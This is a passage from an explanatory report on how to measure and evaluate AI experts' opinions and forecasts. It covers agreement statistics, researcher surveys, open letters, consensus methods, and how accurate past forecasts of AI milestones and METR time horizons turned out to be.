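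Limiting the variance of ratings within each task guarantees a minimum alpha, which depends on the total variance across all tasks. If the ratings across all tasks were spread evenly over the five points of the scale, their total variance would be 2. Keeping each task's variance at 1 or less would then keep alpha at 0.5 or above, whatever the experts thought at first. If the ratings were more bunched, with a total variance of 1.25, the same limit would guarantee an alpha of at least 0.2.

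The team doesn't specify in its description of the method when it calculated alpha, so this may or may not have affected the published figures. Alpha from the first ratings of each task would fairly measure how far independent experts agree, while alpha from the final ratings would partly reflect the team's own rule. It is sensible to add reviews to get a better average for a disputed task, but organisers should calculate agreement first.

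Another part of the same study shows how much such a figure can rise when tasks are selected for agreement. Shao and colleagues also asked 1,500 workers how much they wanted AI to take over their tasks. Differences between tasks explained about 5% of the variation in ratings, after allowing for the workers' backgrounds and attitudes. The team also reported the same analysis for 238 tasks chosen partly because workers' ratings of them were close together, and there the share was about 40%.

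### How much of the uncertainty is disagreement?

The measures described so far treat each expert's answer as a single point. When experts give a range or a full set of probabilities, organisers can also separate each expert's uncertainty from the disagreement between experts.

Imagine picking one expert at random and then drawing an outcome, *Y*, from that expert's probabilities. Let *m* be the mean of that expert's forecast and *M* the mean across all the experts. The distance between the outcome and the overall mean has two parts:

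*Y* − *M* = (*Y* − *m*) + (*m* − *M*)

Squaring both sides gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Averaged over all outcomes and experts, the product disappears, because each expert's possible outcomes balance out around that expert's own mean. This leaves:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Suppose two experts forecast how many times a robot will succeed in 100 patient transfers. One expects 40 and the other 60, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 20. Each forecast therefore has a variance of 400, and the variance of the two means is 100. The experts' individual uncertainty accounts for 80% of the total variance, and the disagreement between them accounts for 20%.

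The same split distinguishes Panel A from Panel B if their answers are read as probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, an expert's answer of probability *p* has a variance of *p* × (1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Disagreement accounts for 62.5% of the total variance in Panel A and 8% in Panel B.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used this method to analyse their own survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, economists and AI specialists from industry and policy forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050. For the main questions, they gave a middle estimate, a low figure with a 10% chance of being too high, and a high figure with a 10% chance of being too low. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three numbers and pooled the curves. The table shows the share of the total variance that came from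 differences between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

| Forecast | Economists | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, 2030 | 16% | 15% |
| Economic growth, 2050 | 20% | 32% |
| Share of adults working or seeking work, 2030 | 12% | 16% |
| Share of adults working or seeking work, 2050 | 40% | 62% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10%, 2030 | 14% | 17% |
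| Share of wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | 19% | 18% |

For growth in 2030, about 84% of the variance in the economists' pooled forecast came from each economist's own uncertainty. If their central forecasts had all been the same, the standard deviation of the pooled forecast would have fallen only from 1.49 to 1.37 percentage points. More discussion among economists would do little to narrow such a forecast unless it also gave them new evidence.

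Karger and colleagues conclude that individual uncertainty is much larger than disagreement between forecasters. This holds for most rows of the table, but not for the AI specialists' forecasts of how many adults will be working or seeking work in 2050. Resolving their disagreement would cut the standard deviation of that forecast from 6.9 points to 4.2. This result is less secure than the others because the team had to drop 24% of the specialists' answers, where the fitted curves were inconsistent with one another.

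Karger and colleagues also asked whether experts disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how it will affect the economy. They described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, asked for the probability of each, and collected separate economic forecasts for each one. For growth in 2030, nearly all of the economists' 16% came from different forecasts for the same scenario, and only 0.3% came from different views about which scenario would happen. The team therefore rejects the view, which it attributes to Cunningham, that the dispute is mainly about AI.

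The economists did disagree about AI, with the middle half giving slow progress a probability of anywhere from 17% to 60%. This had little effect on the result because their growth forecasts differed little between scenarios, with medians of 2.0% for slow progress, 2.6% for moderate and 3.3% for rapid. The calculation also merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counted disagreement over which of those two was more likely as disagreement about economics. A rough estimate from the published figures suggests that this accounts for about two of the 16 percentage points, too little to overturn the conclusion for growth.

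Each scenario also combined office work, research and robotics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two economists who forecast growth under rapid progress may have pictured different machines. The forecasters' written reasons suggest that those who departed from the description mostly assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. The rapid scenario included robots that could help in any home or factory, but some of the forecasts for it may assume that machines can write excellent reports while robots still can't do physical work such as lifting a patient.

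## How can one tell what researchers as a whole believe?

Even if all 12 members of a panel rate the patient transfer at 25%, a health ministry can't conclude that roboticists in general think machines aren't ready. The 12 may have recommended one another, or they may all have read the same test results. The ministry could also miss a real consensus if most roboticists hold the same opinion but don't mention it because each thinks they are in the minority.

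### Misjudging colleagues

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, knew little about each other's opinions in 2022. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked them whether they agreed with 32 contested statements. Respondents also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. The table shows some of the largest gaps between guessed and actual agreement, with one accurate guess for comparison.

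| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Larger versions of existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| The field should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Better data and more accurate models can solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
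| Most research in the field is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

The survey took place a few months before the release of ChatGPT, so the opinions it recorded are out of date. The gaps between predicted and actual opinions still show how wrong researchers can be about what their colleagues believe. An early-career researcher might have avoided work that drew on linguistics because they feared reviewers would dislike it, even though four in five colleagues wanted more such work.

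Some of the gaps may be due to ignorance rather than false beliefs. People with no idea what their colleagues think will pick the middle band or scatter across all five, and either way their average guess will be close to 50%. But ignorance doesn't explain the result on other disciplines, where only 11% of respondents chose the correct band, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses were off by 20.9 points on average, slightly more than any other group.

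The guesses may also have been more accurate than they look, because the respondents may not have represented the field. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the 6,323 authors who qualified. Of the respondents, 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, and 37% had heard of the survey on Twitter. The average guess of 47% would be right if 49% of the authors who didn't respond believed in scaling. That seems unlikely, because it is nearly three times the share among respondents. Michael and colleagues suspect instead that public debate about ever-larger models gave a false impression of what most researchers thought.

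Nobody appears to have repeated the full survey. The nearest successor, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), has a different subject. Of its 303 respondents, 29% considered current language systems intelligent. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), four groups of experts predicted their own group's median answer to a question about public belief in conscious computers. Each group's average prediction was too low, by 3.6 to 8.4 percentage points, and chance could explain each gap. The true medians were between 55% and 66%, so a guess of 50% for every group would have been off by about 11 points on average, nearly twice the experts' average error.

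### Twelve experts who read the same results

If all 12 experts base their ratings on the same benchmark results, and those results overstate what the robots can do, all 12 ratings will be too high and averaging them won't correct the error.

Suppose each expert's error has a shared part, which comes from the common source, and a private part. If the two parts vary equally, the correlation between any two experts' errors, *r*, is 0.5. Averaging the answers of *n* such experts shrinks the private part but leaves the shared part as it was:

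variance of the average's error = (variance of one expert's error ÷ *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With independent experts, *r* is zero and the last bracket is 1. The panel is therefore worth this many independent experts:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between experts' errors, *r*, is 0.5, a panel of 12 is equivalent to 12 ÷ 6.5, or about 1.8, independent experts. Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, which is 2. Adding variety helps much more. If six of the 12 have read the benchmark results and the other six have watched robots at work, and errors are correlated within each group but not between them, the panel is equivalent to about 3.4 independent experts.

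Organisers can't estimate *r* from how closely the experts' answers match, because experts can agree just as closely when they are all wrong. To estimate it, organisers need questions whose answers they can check.

A consensus built on shared sources is weaker evidence about machines, but it is still a consensus. If every roboticist believes the same flattering paper, the field does agree, though on little evidence. The formula also applies to sampling. Twelve people from one laboratory whose opinions have a correlation of 0.5 reveal about as much about the field's average opinion as two roboticists picked at random.

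Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

### Why researchers keep quiet

Secrecy makes company scientists reluctant to join panels, and those who join may have to leave out their best evidence. For example, an engineer who has watched an unreleased robot move patients may have signed an agreement not to discuss it. An anonymous poll lets the engineer give a rating without naming the machine, but then nobody else can check the rating.

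Staff sometimes speak more freely when they leave. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that an Anthropic researcher quit, warning that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of racing towards superintelligence. One resignation doesn't show how many colleagues agree. Some may share the worry but stay for the salary or because they hope to change things from inside, and those who think the warning is wrong have little reason to answer it in public.

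University researchers face a different pressure. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), an international society of AI researchers, reports that the field went through several "winters" after promising too much, and that researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future. Many machine-learning researchers even avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". The Center for AI Safety kept its 2023 open letter, *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, short because the organisers thought people found such concerns difficult to voice. A professor may therefore hide a belief that machines will soon surpass humans, while a company researcher may hide doubts about the employer's product. Together, these pressures could make researchers' public statements either overstate or understate what they expect of AI.

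Other people stay silent because the question lies outside their specialty. AAAI let the 475 respondents to its survey choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, but only 31% chose embodied AI, which covers robots. A language specialist can reasonably skip a question about lifting patients, but those who answer may be unusually keen on the topic. Of those who answered on embodied AI, 75% agreed that it mattered for the future of AI research, but AAAI warns that these respondents were self-selected.

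### Counting papers and polling specialists

Climate scientists have measured consensus by classifying published papers instead of surveying researchers. John Cook and colleagues (2013) collected 11,944 abstracts of climate papers published from 1991 to 2011. Raters classified each abstract as endorsing the claim that humans are causing global warming, rejecting it, expressing uncertainty about it or taking no position. About 66% took no position, and 97% of the rest endorsed the claim.

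The 97% figure therefore comes from a third of the papers. Authors rarely restate what their readers already accept, so many of the others probably agreed, but counting papers can't confirm this. It also gives more weight to prolific authors and measures only what authors believed at the time of writing. The method would work badly in robotics, because a typical paper reports what one machine did in one laboratory without stating whether machines in general can do the job, and failed trials often go unpublished.

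Polling specialists can reveal views that their papers don't state. Krista Myers and colleagues (2021) surveyed Earth scientists and found that 91% agreed that humans were the main cause of warming. Agreement rose to 100% among those who had published most on climate change. Only about 25% of those invited replied, so non-response may have biased the results. It is encouraging that agreement rose with expertise, but a similar pattern would be harder to interpret in AI, because people who have published 20 papers on a technique probably chose it because they believed in it.

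### One question for 20,085 scientists

Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, tried to get more replies by making their survey very quick to answer. They listed academic scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries. In June 2023 a colleague at each institution, usually a philosopher, sent every scientist listed there a short personal email with a link to a single statement. Scientists could respond in about ten seconds, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A unique code stopped anyone from voting twice, and the team deleted the codes when the survey closed after four weeks. To keep individual votes anonymous, the team also left out any group of fewer than ten scientists in one field at one institution.

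Of the 20,085 people invited, 6,807 replied (33.9%), more than twice the rate in the 2023 survey of AI authors. Of those who replied, 93.2% agreed with the test statement that science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Agreement was 95.2% among the first 4,505 replies, so it must have been about 89% among the rest. If the people who never replied resembled the late repliers, about 91% of everyone invited would agree.

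Wording mattered even for such a simple statement. At Argentina's national research council, only 78% of respondents agreed with it. The team suspected that the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" was the problem, so they polled the council again with a Spanish sentence meaning that scientific evidence shows the claim to be true. This time 142 of 143 respondents agreed.

Vickers and colleagues therefore recommend using 93% as a baseline. If scientists agree this much about a fact as well established as the cause of COVID-19, a later poll with the same method needn't come closer to 100% to count as a solid consensus. This is more sensible than picking a threshold in advance, though the baseline applies only to polls with similar wording and respondents. The network has since grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 scientists.

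The method suits broad claims better than capability judgements. A fair description of the patient transfer takes about two hundred words, and few people would read that much to answer a ten-second poll. The team also left out scientists in industry, partly because their email addresses are rarely public. In AI, leaving out industry would exclude many of the people who build the systems.

### Asking people to predict the answers

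In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed another use for people's guesses about each other. Organisers ask each person for an answer and for the share of respondents they expect to give each answer, then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group predicted.

Suppose four of 12 experts have seen a robot move patients and say "yes", and the other eight say "no". The eight don't know about the robot and expect only 10% of the panel to say "yes". The four realise that few people have seen it and expect 25%. The average prediction is 15%, but the actual share is 33%, so the method selects "yes". A majority vote would have selected "no". The method can detect rare knowledge because people who have it usually know that it is rare.

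The method is designed to find the right answer, which may be one that most experts reject, so it can't measure consensus. It also needs a question with a true answer, so it can't be used on whether researchers should learn more from other disciplines. It assumes, too, that people's predictions reflect what they know about the evidence. In the 2022 language survey, 83% of respondents rejected the statement about scaling, but on average they had predicted that 53% would, so the surprisingly popular answer was that scaling would not be enough. But if respondents overestimated support for scaling because its enthusiasts posted more on Twitter, the gap is not a sign that the sceptics knew more.

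### Testing for one shared set of answers

Cultural consensus theory, which Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder published in 1986, estimates what a group believes from the pattern of matches between its members' answers. They designed it for anthropologists who ask people about their own culture without knowing the correct answers themselves. The theory assumes that everyone draws on one shared set of answers, that some people know more of it than others, and that people guess when they don't know.

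For yes-or-no questions, let *d* be the share of the answers a person knows. Two people match whenever both know the answer, and half the time otherwise. This gives:

2 × (share of matching answers) − 1 = *d*₁ × *d*₂

Suppose experts 1 and 2 match on 70% of the questions, experts 1 and 3 on 74%, and experts 2 and 3 on 65%. The products of each pair's values are then 0.40, 0.48 and 0.30. Only one set of positive values fits all three products, in which expert 1 knows 80% of the shared answers, expert 2 knows 50% and expert 3 knows 60%. The organisers can then give expert 1 more weight when they work out the shared answers.

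With more people, the organisers use factor analysis, a technique for finding the fewest underlying patterns that can explain all the matches. By the usual rule of thumb, one shared set of answers explains the matches well if the strongest pattern is at least three times as strong as the next and nobody's *d* is negative. If roboticists and language researchers had different sets of answers, a strong second pattern would appear, and the organisers should report two bodies of opinion instead of one average.

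This is a more demanding test than a majority threshold because it uses every question at once. It needs a few dozen questions on one subject, so the OECD's 13 occupational tasks would probably be too few. Its main weakness for AI is that it assumes people's answers match only because they know the shared answers or happen to guess alike. If a widely read paper misled half the panel, the method would count their shared error as knowledge and rate the experts who had spotted it as ignorant. It also cannot correct for a poor sample, so it can show that a panel has one shared view but not that the field does.

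### Signatures without a denominator

Open letters are a popular way to show what AI researchers think. In 2023, AI experts and public figures signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Skai.gr's *Πάνω από 1.100 στελέχη του κλάδου ζητούν «φρένο» στα πιο ισχυρά μοντέλα* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 people in the industry, including the head of Anthropic, urged the United States to lead an international effort to slow the most advanced AI. The journalist Alina Maria Stan reports in *The window for action may close* (2026) that in September Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion". In October, 400 scientists asked for an international body to oversee the most powerful models, as Amprazis (2026) reports in *Συναγερμός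 από 400 κορυφαίους επιστήμονες*.

We can't tell from these numbers what share of researchers agrees. If 10,000 people could have signed the July appeal, 1,100 signatures are 11% of them, but if 200,000 could have, they are about 0.6%. Those who didn't sign include people who disagreed, people who agreed but disliked a phrase or feared their employer, and people who never saw the letter. The signatures therefore give a minimum for support but no maximum. People may also sign because they admire earlier signatories, in which case their decisions are not independent.

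Vickers and colleagues make the same point about letters against established science. More than 1,000 people with scientific or technical qualifications have signed a statement of dissent from the theory of evolution. The signatories include mathematicians, surgeons and civil engineers, and the world has at least ten million scientists if the term is defined that broadly. A thousand dissenters out of ten million is compatible with 99.99% agreement.

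When some of the field's best-known researchers sign a letter of warning, it is good evidence that at least some serious experts believe the warning. To learn how many others do, the organisers could send the same text to a random sample of researchers and ask whether they agree, disagree or have no opinion.

### The 76% who doubted scaling

In a widely repeated result from the AAAI survey, published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to artificial general intelligence. The technology site TechSpot reported this as the view of 76% of 475 AI researchers.

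That is probably the wrong denominator, because respondents chose their topics. 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% those on embodied AI, and 36% those for another chapter of the report, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If between 31% and 55% answered the questions on general intelligence, then 76% of them is about 110 to 200 people, or 24% to 42% of all respondents.

The respondents weren't a cross-section of the field either. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and 53% were in North America. Many were sympathetic to symbolic AI, an older tradition based on explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered the question about reasoning, 62% thought symbolic techniques would have to supply at least half of what a system needs for human-level reasoning. People with that view would naturally doubt that scaling was enough.

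In the 2022 language survey, 83% of respondents rejected a strong claim about scaling, but this is weak confirmation of the AAAI result. Both surveys relied on volunteers who were mostly North American and mostly academics, so they could easily share the same bias. They also asked about different goals. A researcher who doubts that scaling alone will produce general intelligence may still expect it soon by other means. The AAAI result is fair evidence that doubts about scaling were common among academics in early 2025, but it doesn't establish that there was a consensus in the field. The systems respondents had in mind are also nearly two years old now.

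### Should AI researchers seek formal consensus?

Some researchers think the field should work towards agreement as well as measure it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference with over 16,000 attendees in 2024, lead this work. Policy makers already depend on unsettled technical judgements. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires some developers to test their models in line with the "state of the art", but researchers haven't agreed on which tests qualify. They also disagree about whether the computing power used to train a model indicates its danger well enough to determine which models a law should cover.

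Bommasani's example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, genders and disciplines. The authors meet repeatedly and try to agree by arguing instead of voting. If they can't agree, their report describes the disagreement. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. For AI, Bommasani suggests starting with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

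One objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani replies that climate scientists once did too, and that people who disagree about the dangers of AI can still agree on how to measure them. Others think a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani answers that NeurIPS already accepts papers on the subject. The conference's dependence on industry money is harder to dismiss. Bommasani believes that rules on conflicts of interest can manage it, but companies would gain or lose a great deal from a statement on which tests to require.

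Seeking agreement can also distort the result. Critics of the IPCC argue that its authors concentrate on expected outcomes, where they can agree on numbers, and play down extreme ones. In AI, experts disagree most about the extreme risks, so a consensus report might leave out what policy makers most need to hear. Sarma and colleagues think that "structured disagreement matters more than consensus" and that policy makers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values.

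Formal consensus seems most useful for narrow technical questions, such as which trials would show that a robot can lift patients safely, and least useful for forecasts. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the United Nations set up after Bommasani wrote, could try the same approach. However, a committee's agreed text shows what its members were willing to sign after long negotiation, which may differ from what the field believes. The organisers could record each member's private opinion before the first meeting, and afterwards send the final text to a random sample of researchers. If every member signs but only 60% of the sample agrees, the text does not represent a consensus in the field.

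## How accurate have experts' judgements been?

A panel can represent its field and agree closely on whether a machine can do the patient transfer, yet still be wrong. Measuring its accuracy requires comparing its judgement with an outcome. For a forecast, the outcome is whether the event happened by the stated date. For a capability judgement, it is the result of running a system on the same task.

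### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If *p* is the stated probability, and *x* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *x*)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a roboticist gives an 80% chance that a robot will pass a lifting trial this year, 60% that it will learn to open ward doors and 10% that it will hold a conversation with a patient. Only the first happens. The roboticist's score is (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.01) ÷ 3 = 0.14. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

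Forecasters can't expect to improve their score by exaggerating. If someone believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 events they rate at 70% should happen. When experts forecast dates, about half of the events should happen by the date they gave a 50% chance. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell good robots from bad ones. For example, if 30% of lifting trials succeed, someone who says 30% for every robot is perfectly calibrated.

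### Nine milestones from 2016

Enough time has passed to check forecasts from the 2016 survey of AI authors. The table shows eight of the survey's 32 milestones and one of its four occupations, with the 50% dates that Grace and colleagues calculated. Between 28 and 45 people answered for each of the eight milestones. The survey had no judges to decide when a machine had met a milestone, so the verdicts are based on public demonstrations and can be disputed.

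| Milestone | 50% date | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translate popular languages as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Met by about 2024 |
| Write a school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Met by about 2023 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2024 | Met by about 2021 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Met in 2025 |
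| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Largely met in 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Demonstrations, but apparently none that matches shop staff |
| Assemble any LEGO set with non-specialised robot hardware | 2024 | Small models, but apparently not any set |
| Beat the fastest runners in a 5 km city race on two legs | 2028 | Probably met in 2026 |
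| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a human | 2027 | Driverless freight on some routes, but not the whole job |

Five of the nine dates had arrived by the end of 2026, and machines had met three of those five milestones on time. All three were in software, and the two missed milestones were in robotics. The forecasts were too late for most of the software milestones and too early for the two that involve handling objects. Taken together, the respondents look well calibrated, because three out of five is as close to half as possible.

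The largest errors were in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best human scored 90. That was about 25 years ahead of the forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. People had posed those problems, and the theorem milestone also requires the machine to choose what to prove, so it is rated only "largely met".

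Researchers' forecasts were little better after they had seen modern language models. According to Todd, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey in December 2024, and their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution found by AI to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

The 5 km race is the exception among the physical milestones. In April 2026 a two-legged robot made by the Chinese company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in a little over 50 minutes, faster than any human has. At that pace it would cover 5 km in about 12 minutes, and the human record on the road is nearly 13. It did not race elite runners over 5 km, so the milestone is only "probably" met. Unlike running, the patient transfer requires a robot to grip something soft or awkward, so the forecasts for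 laundry and LEGO are a better guide to how experts might misjudge it. Two milestones are very little evidence, though.

The respondents got the order of the software milestones about right, expecting simple code and translation well before mathematics. But they misjudged how soon robots would progress relative to software. They expected laundry before any of the other eight milestones in the table, and it is one of the few that machines still haven't clearly met.

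Later respondents corrected some of these errors. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared across the surveys, 15 had later predicted dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. A later date was sensible for laundry but a change in the wrong direction for some software tasks. However, the organisers kept asking about tasks even if they thought machines could already do them, and respondents may have struggled to give a date for something that had already happened.

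### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a proper comparison between specialists and skilled forecasters, because both gave probabilities for the same events. In 2022 it brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters to answer 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025.

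The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened in AI. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and QuALITY is a reading test with long passages. The last row gives the Brier score, with each outcome treated as a yes-or-no event.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
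| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Brier score | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Both groups did much worse than someone answering 50% every time. However, the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four outcomes, so a forecaster who missed it would get all four wrong.

The experts did better on AI, but not on the tournament as a whole. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The experts' forecasts about green technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while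 experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made the AI specialists' forecasts more accurate but the climate specialists' less accurate. The AI specialists' better scores may therefore come partly from a general tendency among specialists to expect fast progress in their own subject, and not only from knowing more.

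Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two very simple rules: predict no change, or predict that the current trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. Still, anyone who asks experts for a forecast should also extrapolate the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

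Short-run accuracy also did not help identify whose long-run views to trust, because participants who scored better on the 38 questions were about as worried about catastrophe by 2100 as those who scored worse.

### A forecast overtaken within weeks

In spring 2026, members of LEAP forecast the time horizon of AI agents, a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of the longest software task that an agent completes with a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records their times. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts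 an 80% success rate.

The best model had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours when the LEAP survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That result already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was within half an hour of the other two.

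The experts' median answer fits the slow long-run trend, but progress seems to have followed a faster one. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Doubling every six and a half months, which is about that rate, would take the horizon from 1.5 hours in April to about 3.7 hours by the end of December, close to the experts' median. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would take it to 6.4 hours.

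Cotra, who works at METR, made a similar mistake in January 2026 when forecasting the 50% horizon. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra forecast 24 hours in case progress had sped up. By March, a newer model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

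In October, Todd thought the 80% horizon was on track to reach 6 hours by the end of 2026, about 75% above the LEAP experts' median. The final score will depend on which version of the measure the organisers use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update published in November, describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR had already warned that its older set of tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

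The measure is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. The May result of 3.1 hours could then be anything from 1.3 to 7.1 hours, though the doubling time would hardly change. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

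An expert who correctly predicts METR's time horizon could still be wrong about what AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic marking, which much office work lacks.

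### Who did best over 18 months?

Todd compared forecasts by several groups with events up to October 2026. Leaders of AI companies came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic. A reader would have done well to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. AI experts underestimated progress, and superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. Todd also rates *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, as one of the most accurate forecasts, because actual progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

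Todd's own LEAP forecasts were bolder than most but still underestimated progress. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd predicted 23% by the same date, and models had reached 53% a year before it. Todd thinks only the revenue forecast may have been too optimistic. Its median was $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, though in October Todd still expected the result to fall within the forecast range. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

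Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, much as Cotra did later. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecast that adds two points each time will soon be too low.

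This scoring is informal. Todd picked the forecasts, took part in the contest and did not calculate Brier scores. More importantly, any period of fast progress favours whoever predicted the most progress. Company leaders have a commercial reason to be optimistic, and that optimism would have made their forecasts about laundry in 2016 less accurate. A fair ranking would need to include some questions on which progress was slower than expected.

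### Checking the OECD's ratings

Testers can check a capability judgement by giving a system the questions the experts judged and marking its answers as they would a person's. A pass shows that machines can do the task, but a failure shows only that the tested system can't. The OECD's experts could consider any established technique and allow time for adapting it. The system should also date from about the time of the judgement, since a pass three years later may only mean that the technology has improved.

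The OECD tested versions of GPT on questions from its PISA tests. The table compares the results with the closest expert ratings. For literacy and numeracy, the ratings are the share of questions on a test for adults that most experts thought AI could answer, so the comparison is rough. For science, the ratings are also for PISA questions, and are simple averages of the experts' confidence across easy, medium and hard questions.

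| Subject | Experts' judgement | GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy or reading | 80% (2021) | 73% | Above the average student |
| Numeracy or mathematics | 66% (2021 and 2022) | 35% | 40% |
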